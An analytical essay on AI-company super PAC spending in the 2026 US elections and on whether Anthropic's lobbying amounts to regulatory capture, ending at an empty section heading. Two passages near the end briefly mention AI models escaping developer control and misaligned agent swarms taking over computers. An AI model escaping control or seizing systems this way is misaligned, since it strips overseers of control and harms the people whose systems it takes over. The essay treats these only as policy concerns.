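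Each side said it was responding to the other. In The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, Leading the Future said that it supported a national framework and that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong". A spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic super PAC in the Public First network, said its opponents wanted to end Bores's career in retaliation for the RAISE Act.

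Most of the money arrived in the last few weeks before the vote. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $4.17 million spent against Bores and $5.5 million for him. A week before the vote, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*, reported $7.6 million against him and $10 million for him. The headline attributed the $10 million to Anthropic, although the company had barred the use of its gift in elections. The final count against Bores was about $8 million. Counts of the money for him range from $12 million to $19 million, mainly because they include different groups.

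| Count | Against Bores | For Bores | Groups counted on his side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, early June | $4.17 million | $5.5 million | Jobs and Democracy, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC |
| Politico, after the vote | $8 million | Over $18 million | All super PACs that favour strict AI rules |
| Politico, after the vote | – | About $12 million | Public First network only |
| Rogelberg, after the vote | $8 million | $19 million | All super PACs that favour AI safety rules |
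| Stan, November | Over $8.1 million | About $15 million | Public First network only |

The higher totals, from Politico and from Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, include spending by You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen that works mainly on AI regulation, and by Dream NYC, which supported only Bores. The Public First network's own spending is less certain. Sledge found in federal records that the two rival networks together spent $21.3 million on the race. Subtracting the $8.1 million that Stan reported for Leading the Future leaves $13.2 million for Public First, which is between Politico's figure and Stan's. The other groups on Bores's side would then have spent $5 million to $6 million.

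White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $105.6 million in AI and crypto money across the Manhattan primary and the Senate races in Ohio and Nebraska. Ohio accounted for $64.2 million and Nebraska for about $14.1 million, which leaves roughly $27 million for Manhattan. That matches the total from Rogelberg's figures of $19 million and $8 million.

Employees of AI companies paid for part of the campaign for Bores. Transformer reported that Dream NYC had raised $402,510 by the end of March, nearly all of it from Daniel Ziegler of Anthropic and Dylan Mavrides of the trading firm Jane Street. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also gave to Public First PAC, according to Axios, and that PAC passed money on to Jobs and Democracy.

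Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote. Bores came second in a field of five, about 5,000 votes behind according to The Information, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

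### How each side read the result

Brad Carson, who runs Public First, called the loss "a tactical defeat" and "a strategic victory". He told Politico that the race had shown how much money supporters of AI safety could raise, and that pressure from his super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. The first claim is fair, but the second gives his group too much credit, because OpenAI's employees had also been pressing the company over the same issue for weeks.

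Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, dismissed this as spin. He told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion" but could not.

Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, and its election-night statement did not mention Bores. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI as head of strategic futures, wrote that it would not be "crazy to argue" that the group should have supported Bores, given Lasher's position on data centres.

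Some critics think Leading the Future helped Bores by attacking him. The day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Bores had gained support after the attacks. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash carried him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

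Bores could have risen without a backlash, because little-known candidates often gain as a campaign goes on and he had up to $19 million of friendly advertising. But much of that money came in response to the attacks, so the attacks may have helped him even if every negative ad lost him votes. Without Leading the Future, he would have faced less hostile advertising, but he would also have raised less money and received far less press coverage, and nobody knows whether the group helped or hurt him overall.

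Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. Observers expected him to win, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. But the race was close enough that about 2,500 voters switching from Lasher to Bores would have reversed the result. Either the $8 million or Bloomberg's $10 million might have swayed that many.

### The other primaries

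Leading the Future supported three Republicans in the 3 March House primaries in Texas and North Carolina, and all three won, according to Axios. It spent $750,000 on Chris Gober and about $500,000 each on Jessica Steinmann and Laurie Buckhout. Steinmann also had Trump's endorsement, which helps a great deal in a Republican primary.

The Public First network's results that night were less decisive. It spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, who finished a little over 1,000 votes ahead and faced a recount. In Texas, the network backed the Republicans Alex Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred, who all went to runoffs. Public First's money is more likely to have decided Foushee's race than any of the others, because almost any sizeable effort could have decided a race that close.

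The networks first opposed each other directly in Illinois, two weeks later. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent over $1 million trying to return the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr. to the House, and Jobs and Democracy spent about $1 million against him. Jackson lost to Donna Miller, a county commissioner, as Brown (2026) reported in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*. The result counts as a success for Public First, but Jackson had pleaded guilty in a fraud scandal in 2013, and Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, had spent over $800,000 against another of Miller's rivals. Brown also noted that both AI super PACs opposed progressives who wanted fairly heavy regulation of technology. Public First, though it supported AI safeguards, therefore did not always support the candidate who wanted the most regulation.

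The networks often backed candidates who were already ahead. In Massachusetts, Think Big spent over $700,000 on Dan Koh in a Democratic primary that, according to White, Koh led by 15 to 20 points. The networks also often backed incumbents, who, as Kovacevich pointed out, overwhelmingly win.

### The general election

By mid-August, AI groups had spent $55.5 million on federal races, according to White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, cited by the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). By election day the total was $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. More than $20 million more went to state races, mostly from Meta and Google.

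In White's breakdown by party, more money benefited Democrats ($50.2 million) than Republicans ($28.8 million), but only because of Bores's race. The breakdown counts an attack on one Democrat in a primary as help for the other Democrats, so all of the roughly $27 million spent on that race counts as benefiting Democrats. Without it, the Democratic total is about $23 million.

The two networks did most of their spending in primaries, $50.7 million by Sledge's count, and became much more cautious afterwards. By 29 October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Public First may also have held back because its super PACs had less than $2 million left at the end of September. But Leading the Future put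 about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, and still had over $20 million afterwards.

Its largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Stan put the spending at $4.8 million. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money across Graham's primary runoff and the general election. The Democrat Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

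Buckhout, one of the three March primary winners backed by Leading the Future, also lost in November to Don Davis, the Democratic incumbent in North Carolina's 1st District. After the primaries, Axios had written that all three winners were running in Republican seats and were almost certain to reach Congress. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC funded partly by technology workers, had spent $612,000 against Buckhout, more than the $509,000 Leading the Future had spent on her primary.

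The Public First network's record in November was mixed:

- In Alabama's 2nd District, it had spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques win his primary. He lost to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, even though the state had redrawn the district to favour Republicans.
- In Colorado's 8th District, it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. He lost to Manny Rutinel, the author of a state AI bill, who had also received $977,000 of help from You Can Push Back in his primary.
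- In Nebraska, Senator Pete Ricketts won a surprisingly hard race. The network had spent $263,000 on him, but only in his primary. Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But in a Fortune tally of the closest races, cited by Stan, most Republicans backed by either network lost. The more likely cause of these defeats is the national swing to the Democrats, who took both chambers of Congress and flipped six governorships, as Hendrix (2026) described in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*. A swing that large would have defeated many of these candidates whoever paid for their ads. It probably also helped Rutinel, so his victory is weak evidence of Public First's power, just as Graham's defeat is weak evidence of Leading the Future's weakness.

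The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent about $2 million supporting Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, all of whom lost. Its spending ranged from $81,000 in Kansas to just over $1 million in Michigan.

Anger about AI may have contributed to the swing. Hendrix cited an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. In a CBS exit poll, most voters opposed a data centre in their community, and those who did tended to vote Democratic. The same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. But Democrats were already more likely to distrust the industry, and exit polls can't show how many people changed their vote because of AI.

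### Why win rates mislead

After the election, a spokesman for Fairshake told a newsletter that the crypto network had supported winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, divided the races by how close they were:

| Fairshake's races | Won | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
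| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| Both | 84 | 92 | 91% |

Fairshake won 56% of the 18 competitive races, barely better than a coin toss, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side. It could have lost all 18 and still reported a win rate of 80%. Crypto groups spent only about $150,000 in each of 26 seats where they backed the favourite, so a few million dollars can add many victories to a group's record.

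White's figures for crypto and AI groups together show the same pattern. Safe seats were 61% of the contests they entered but received 18% of their money, while competitive races were 26% of the contests and received 72%. In *Election results*, White also scored the groups' primary spending in 88 of the seats on the November ballot. The groups achieved their aim in 80 of those seats, or 91%, but only 72% of the money had gone to the winning side.

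The next table lists contested races in which the AI networks' spending and the outcome are both clear. It counts a primary win as a loss if the candidate then lost in November.

| Race | Leading the Future network | Public First network | Who got the result they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $13.2 million for Bores | Leading the Future |
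| Illinois 2nd, primary | Over $1 million for Jackson | About $1 million against Jackson | Public First |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham | – | Neither |
| North Carolina 1st | $0.5 million for Buckhout | – | Neither |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $0.96 million for Marques | Neither |
| Colorado 8th | – | $0.6 million against Evans | Public First |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $0.26 million for Ricketts | Public First |

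Public First won three of its five races, but only about 12% of its spending on the five went to those three. If Foushee's narrow lead in North Carolina counts as a win, Public First won four of six races, with about 20% of its money on the winning side. Leading the Future won one of its four races, but because that one was the campaign against Bores, about 56% of its money was on the winning side. If the two Texas primaries count as competitive, Leading the Future won three of six.

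Each network can therefore cite the measure that makes its record look better. With so few races, a single result can also greatly change that record. The Public First super PACs spent about half of their election money for the cycle supporting Bores. If 2,500 Manhattan voters had chosen differently, nearly all of Public First's money would have gone to winners, and Leading the Future would have lost all four races in the table.

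### What the advertisements talked about

Koltai examined over 300 online video ad campaigns that the two AI networks ran for and against midterm candidates between January and late October 2026. She found the ads in Google's public archive of political advertising and used federal filings to trace the money behind them. The ads often did not mention AI. The archive covers only ads bought through Google, so her study offers little evidence about broadcast television or leaflets. But Brown found much the same in Illinois, where television ads and fliers "only occasionally alluded" to the industries paying for them.

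Both networks changed their message to suit the audience. Leading the Future funded an ad praising Ben McAdams, a Democratic candidate in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", and the Texas ad that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". In Texas, Public First's super PACs ran ads for De La Cruz, a Republican, and Allred, a Democrat, that took opposite positions on Trump. None of these four ads mentioned AI.

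Leading the Future has an obvious reason to avoid the subject of AI. In a March NBC poll cited by Rogelberg, 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Public First's position is more popular, but it may avoid the subject because a group that simply wants its candidate to win will talk about issues voters consider more important. In another poll Rogelberg cited, Blue Rose Research asked over 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th in importance, even though it had risen faster than any other.

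Most voters in the NBC exit poll in November called AI and data centres an important factor, which seems to conflict with that ranking, but the questions were different. A voter can call ten issues "major" and still rank AI last among them, and the exit poll included data centres, which many people associate with higher electricity bills. Five months of campaigning may also have made AI more important to voters.

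Candidates themselves were much more willing to talk about technology. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies to account. By some estimates they spent $60 million on such ads, after running only two between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight Project wants Democrats to campaign this way, and its count includes ads about billionaires and data centres as well as AI. In North Carolina, Buckhout's opponents ran an ad attacking her for accepting help from Leading the Future, an AI super PAC.

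Because the super PACs' ads did not mention AI, their victories are hard to interpret as a public verdict on it. Someone who voted for Gober because he was a "MAGA warrior" expressed no opinion on whether Congress should override state AI laws, though the winner may still know who paid for the ad.

### How many votes advertising can change

Research on campaign effects gives reason to doubt that this money decided many general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In these experiments, campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters, and researchers compared their choices with those of voters who weren't contacted. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact made months before an election sometimes persuaded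 people, but the effect faded before they voted.

Most of those experiments tested visits, phone calls and mail, but the AI super PACs relied heavily on video. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested video ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 survey experiments with about 34,000 people, published as *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020). On average, watching an ad changed people's vote intentions by less than one percentage point. The effect varied little with the ad's content or the viewer's party.

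*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, 2022) found that advertising affected results at every level, with much larger effects in contests for lower offices than in presidential races. Presidential candidates are so well known that one more ad tells voters little about them. Advertising worked mainly by persuading voters, rather than by getting a party's supporters to turn out. The paper studied elections from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets, where voters saw different numbers of ads.

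These findings are consistent if ads work best on voters who have little other information about the candidates. In a general election, most people vote by party. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, many are unknown, and few people vote, so persuading a modest number of voters can change the result. Kalla and Broockman found persuasive effects in primaries. By that reasoning, the AI networks spent most of their money where it could have the most effect, and their later spending on safe seats could hardly have changed any outcomes.

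Advertising could matter in the Manhattan primary, which had an open seat, five candidates and a narrow margin. But most of these studies measure the effect of one side's ads, or of one side's advantage in ads, and voters there saw heavy advertising for and against Bores, as well as ads for Lasher. Opposing ads can cancel each other out, and each additional ad probably has less effect than the one before. Dividing $27 million by a standard cost per vote would therefore not give a reliable estimate of how many votes the AI groups moved.

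### Whether politicians changed their behaviour

Kovacevich told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future was threatening anyone who pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, and Public First was promising such people its support.

Several politicians seemed undeterred by the threat. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign and won a state senate seat. Democrats in over a hundred races evidently thought attacking technology companies would win votes. Calvin told Politico that Leading the Future had entered the Bores race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians "don't seem particularly afraid of".

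This evidence overrepresents politicians who defy super PACs, because they do it in public and those who give in usually keep quiet. A legislator who decides not to sponsor an AI bill leaves no record of the decision. Bores also lost his race for Congress, and a cautious politician could conclude that writing the RAISE Act drew $8 million of advertising against him without winning him the seat.

Politico pointed to policy changes since November 2025, when Leading the Future first targeted Bores. The White House had taken more interest in regulating the most advanced models, and OpenAI had begun to support stricter state laws and mandatory federal reviews. These changes came while the industry's super PACs were spending heavily, which suggests that their money did not stop the movement towards regulation. The changes don't show that Public First caused that movement, since the models were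 becoming more capable and the public more worried over the same months.

Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the industry's spending in both parties would "certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote". The first real test will come when the new Congress takes up preemption. Simply comparing members who received help with those who did not would exaggerate the effect, because the networks chose candidates who already agreed with them. Better evidence would come from members who changed their position after a network spent money on their race or threatened to.

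## The charge of regulatory capture, premise by premise

If a legislator changed position after receiving a super PAC's help, that would be evidence of influence. Regulatory capture is a more specific accusation, which critics began making against Anthropic in October 2025, four months before the company announced its first donation to Public First Action.

### What scholars mean by capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it, whereas people had usually assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. The industry may want subsidies, barriers to new competitors, help against substitute products, or fixed prices. Each producer gains a lot from such favours, while millions of customers share the cost and few find it worth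 fighting. To test the theory, Stigler looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and tighter where railways carried freight over short distances and so could lose the most business to trucks.

Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) distinguished a broad and a narrow use of the term. Broadly, capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does, which would include almost every successful lobbying campaign. In the narrow sense, regulated monopolies manipulate the agency meant to control them. This sense hardly fits AI, because Congress has not yet given any agency general power over developers. Anthropic's critics use the term in a sense between these two, to mean that a company shapes a law that will bind it.

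*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that scholars and journalists diagnose capture too readily. It asks for three kinds of evidence: a defensible account of what the public interest requires, proof that the industry intended to move policy away from it and acted on that intent, and proof that policy did move away from it and towards what the industry wanted.

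By that standard, lobbying is only an attempt at influence, and it often fails. A company can also win an argument fairly, if its reasons would have persuaded officials even when offered by someone with no stake in the outcome. And a rule can help a firm by accident, as a ban on lead in paint helps companies that already make lead-free paint. Persuasion is hardest to tell from capture when officials depend on the industry for information. In the same volume, James Kwak described "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share the outlook of the people they regulate without being paid to. AI policy is vulnerable to this because few people outside the leading companies can study the most capable models closely.

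Blocking regulation can count as capture too. Carpenter used the term "corrosive capture" for cases where firms make rules weaker than the public interest requires. The test applied to Anthropic should therefore also apply to Leading the Future. The group has openly opposed strict state laws, so its intent to influence policy is easy to show. There is less evidence that it changed policy. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws before the group existed. New York's governor did weaken the RAISE Act, but the group's ads against Alex Bores only began the week she proposed her changes. Whether those changes left New Yorkers worse off depends on how much good the deleted ban on dangerous releases would have done, which is as hard to estimate as the benefit of the rules Anthropic wants.

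### Sacks's post and Anthropic's reply

In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and criticised people who dismissed its dangers. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to the Washington Examiner, he also said the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he claimed was hurting start-ups. Semafor noted that his accusation centred on what Anthropic's executives said publicly about safety. At that point the company had not given any campaign money.

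Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later. He listed the company's work with the Trump administration and pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The point about the exemption is good as far as it goes. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could want more start-ups that build apps on Claude and fewer that train competing models.

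Sacks, a venture capitalist who backs Innovation Council Action, has interests of his own. That is a reason to check his claims, though it doesn't make them false.

The accusation grew in 2026 along with Anthropic's political budget. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* argued that the company had turned Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found thousands of software vulnerabilities, into the centrepiece of a policy agenda. It called Anthropic "a lobbying firm that happens to have a technological branch". In August the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that, according to people he trusted, Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker's claim is second-hand and therefore weak evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei responded with a long post on X defending Anthropic's approach to regulation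 and to discussing risk.

Put together, these criticisms amount to an argument with five premises. Lobbying reports and campaign filings can test only some of them.

| Premise | What spending records can show | What else would be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic spends money to obtain rules for AI developers | Amounts, dates and subjects | Public statements and draft bills, which reveal its positions |
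| Those rules would burden its rivals more than itself | Nothing | The text of the rules and each company's costs |
| Anthropic spends the money for that reason | Timing, at most | Internal documents, or choices that cost it something |
| The spending moves policy | Whether the money came before the change | An estimate of what would have happened without it |
| The public is worse off | Nothing | An estimate of the harm prevented and the competition lost |

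The full charge requires all five premises to be true. If only the claim about moving policy fails, Anthropic has attempted capture without achieving it. If only the claim about rivals fails, Anthropic could still be guilty of capture on behalf of the whole industry, as Stigler described, but Sacks didn't allege that.

### Spending to obtain rules

This premise is mostly true. Anthropic openly presented its donations to Public First Action as support for stronger rules, and by October its representatives were also showing lawmakers the text of a bill.

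The best objection is that the premise covers only part of the money. Much of Anthropic's lobbying concerns ordinary business such as Pentagon contracts, and the filings don't list the cost of that work separately. Its campaign against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws is a borderline case, because it opposed a federal limit on the states and so preserved existing rules without adding any. Still, by defending state safety laws and endorsing new ones, Anthropic is clearly paying for more regulation of AI developers than it would otherwise face.

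### Who would bear the cost

The usual worry about small companies is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on them. If a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year for staff, outside evaluators and reports, a firm with $100 million in revenue spends 5% of it on compliance. If that firm would otherwise keep a tenth of its revenue as profit, it loses half its profit. A firm with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01%, a share 500 times smaller. With an exemption for firms below $500 million in revenue, the smaller firm would pay none of this.

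| Cost of a $5 million duty as a share of revenue | $100 million firm | $500 million firm | $50 billion firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 5% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Firms below $500 million exempt | 0% | 1% | 0.01% |

With the exemption, the small firm pays nothing and gains a slight advantage over the giant. A company that has just crossed the line bears the heaviest burden, paying a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as the $50 billion firm. A company approaching $500 million would also have a reason to stay below that line for a while. So the exemption answers Sacks's complaint about start-ups, but a milder version of the complaint still applies to mid-sized challengers.

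The research-spending threshold in Anthropic's own framework would still cover some firms with little revenue. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue and a $1 billion research budget would pay $5 million under the example, which is 10% of its revenue but only 0.5% of its research budget. Because investors are covering its losses, the second figure is a better guide to whether the law would stop it.

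Anthropic's main American rivals are large companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, had $350 billion in revenue in 2024, so the same $5 million would be about 0.0014% of that. If fixed costs favour the largest firm, they favour Google over Anthropic.

The critics have a better argument, which is that a law adds less to the costs of a company that already does much of what it requires. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and has started to give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. If a law required $5 million of work and Anthropic already spent $4 million on it, the law would add $1 million to Anthropic's costs and $5 million to those of a rival that had done none of the work. A company can therefore gain by turning its own practices into law, even when the exemption protects every start-up. But OpenAI and Google also publish safety documents, so the difference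 between the leading companies is probably much smaller than in this example. It would be larger for a company such as xAI, Meta or a well-funded newcomer if that company had invested less in testing.

### Raising rivals' costs

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a firm might welcome a rule that costs it money. A firm that tries to drive out competitors by cutting prices loses money at once and may never recover it. If it instead raises its competitors' costs, they will charge more or produce less, and the firm can profit immediately. The tactic is profitable if the market price rises by more than the firm's own average cost.

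Suppose a rule adds $1 to what Anthropic spends on each customer and $3 to what its rivals spend. If the rivals' higher costs push the market price up by $2, Anthropic earns $1 more from every customer it keeps. If competition from foreign models that the law doesn't cover limits the price rise to 50 cents, Anthropic loses 50 cents per customer and needs to win many new ones to make up the loss. Whether the rule benefits Anthropic therefore depends largely on whether customers can switch to a model the law doesn't cover.

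Three of Anthropic's positions fit this theory better than its safety proposals do, because they would cost the company little and its competitors a lot.

**Chip export controls** raise the cost of computing for Chinese developers, who must buy weaker chips or smuggle better ones. They don't raise Anthropic's costs in this way and may even leave more chips for American buyers. But OpenAI and Google gain just as much, so the controls can't help Anthropic against its closest competitors. Many politicians with no ties to Anthropic also support the controls for military reasons. The government can also use the export powers Anthropic argued for against the company itself, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

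**Limits on distillation** would make imitation more expensive. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which lets a developer copy some of the stronger model's abilities for far less than it cost to create them. Anthropic supports laws against what it calls "distillation attacks", and Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were already sharing information to detect them. Each has an obvious commercial interest in stopping copies, and there is also a safety argument, since a copy can have much of the original's skill without its safeguards. A law against using fake accounts to extract outputs on a huge scale would mainly affect deliberate copying, but a broad ban on training with another model's outputs would also restrict university researchers and start-ups, and would protect every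 company that already has a strong model.

Anyone can download the weights of an **open-weight model** and run it without paying the developer, so these models limit what Anthropic can charge. In July 2026 Anthropic declined to sign an open letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that urged Washington not to restrict them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, interpreted this as a defence of tighter controls. Declining to sign a letter is weaker than asking for a ban, but Anthropic's safety proposals could still restrict open models. A developer can't both publish its weights and protect them from outsiders, so a security duty like the one in Anthropic's framework would make it illegal for the largest developers to release open models unless lawmakers made an exception.

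ProMarket reported that some critics suspected the alarm over Claude Mythos was a marketing gimmick and a pretext for keeping models closed. The alarm had a basis in fact, since the model found serious flaws in widely used software. Nobody can recall a downloaded model after discovering that it is dangerous, so a government with no interest in Anthropic's profits might also want some limits on the most capable open models. It would have less reason to restrict weak ones, and if Anthropic lobbied for that, the critics' suspicion would be much easier to believe.

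### What Anthropic intends

Outsiders can see Anthropic's interests far more clearly than its motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. A company in first place has the most to gain from keeping the current rankings. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but still objected to letting him decide the pace.

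Amodei's main defence is that Anthropic has been consistent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that the company had long argued for regulation "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". The essay links to his Senate testimony from July 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller and had no lead to protect, so he is less likely to have invented the safety case for that purpose. But an ambitious start-up can plan for becoming an incumbent, and even if Amodei's belief was sincere in 2023, the company may have other reasons for some of the clauses it drafts in a 2026 bill.

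Critics got better evidence on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a leaked, confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

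An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the company's June framework. The bill was narrower in at least one important way, because the framework's main option would let an agency act on a skipped or flawed evaluation without first showing that a disaster was imminent. The statement is defensible, since the framework also let lawmakers start with something lighter. But the company had chosen to pitch a lighter version while advertising the framework as the strongest proposal available.

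Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. He wrote that it looked like "Anthropic's business interests winning out". After a backlash from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

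Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting heavy rules to crush smaller competitors, while Hashim criticized it for wanting rules too light to stop a dangerous model, including its own. A single strategy could combine the two, with paperwork heavy enough to slow a challenger and a power to block releases so narrow that no agency would ever use it. But the exemptions for smaller developers mean the paperwork would do little to hold back start-ups. The leaked bill is better evidence for corrosive capture, in which a company accepts regulation and then works to weaken the part that could hurt it most.

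Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) then moved back towards stricter rules, proposing legislation with embedded evaluators, audits and "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves. He may have been answering the critics, or he may have held these views all along and lost control of a draft that his lobbyists trimmed to what they thought Congress would pass. Only internal records could show which. Lobbyists often ask for less than their clients want, so the gap between the essay and the bill doesn't prove bad faith.

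### Whether the money moves policy

The Washington Examiner wrote that Anthropic's legislative victories, chiefly the July 2025 defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws, were "likely due in part" to its expensive lobbying team. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, but Google and OpenAI supported it, and state officials from both parties fought it to keep their powers. Anthropic spent under $1 million on all its federal lobbying that quarter, and so small a sum is unlikely to have made the difference.

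The case that the donations to Public First Action produced the state laws Sacks complained about is even weaker. The governors of California and New York signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act before Anthropic made its first gift, so the money can't have helped pass either law. Anthropic's endorsements and private lobbying in the states might have helped, and federal reports would not show that. But "principally responsible" is an extraordinary claim, because many of the AI bills that state legislators introduced that year dealt with subjects such as deepfakes and automated hiring.

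Later results are no more impressive. Congress has not passed a federal safety law, and the Trump administration approved chip sales to China that Anthropic opposed. Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act resemble some of what Anthropic asked for, but OpenAI also came to support SB 315, and public alarm about AI rose sharply over the same months, so Anthropic's money is one of several possible causes. The safest conclusion for now is that the spending has bought attention and access, but there is no clear case yet of it changing a law.

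### Whether the public is worse off

The answer depends on what the law is compared with. Carpenter and Moss distinguished strong capture, in which the public would do better with no regulation, from weak capture, in which the regulation still does some good but less than it should. If Anthropic had shaped a law to its advantage, that law could be worse than an ideal one but still better than none.

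Whether a law justifies its compliance costs depends partly on the size of the disaster it might prevent. As a rough calculation, if ten developers each spent $5 million a year on compliance, the direct cost would be $50 million. To justify that, a law would have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by five percentage points, which is a lot to ask, but the yearly chance of a $200 billion disaster by only one in 4,000. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" by taking over computers across the internet. Readers who find that plausible will think the compliance costs trivial, but those who think he is exaggerating to sell regulation will not accept the estimate, and they have reason to be wary of a figure from a man whose company would help to write the rules.

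Direct costs are also the smallest part of the total. If a law kept out one company that would have forced prices down, or stopped the release of open models that thousands of researchers use, the loss could be many times $50 million. The details of Anthropic's proposals therefore matter more to the capture charge than the size of its donations. Testing requirements for the few largest developers would probably restrict competition very little, but broad limits on distillation or open models could restrict it a great deal and would need a correspondingly large safety benefit to justify them.

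### The antitrust exemption

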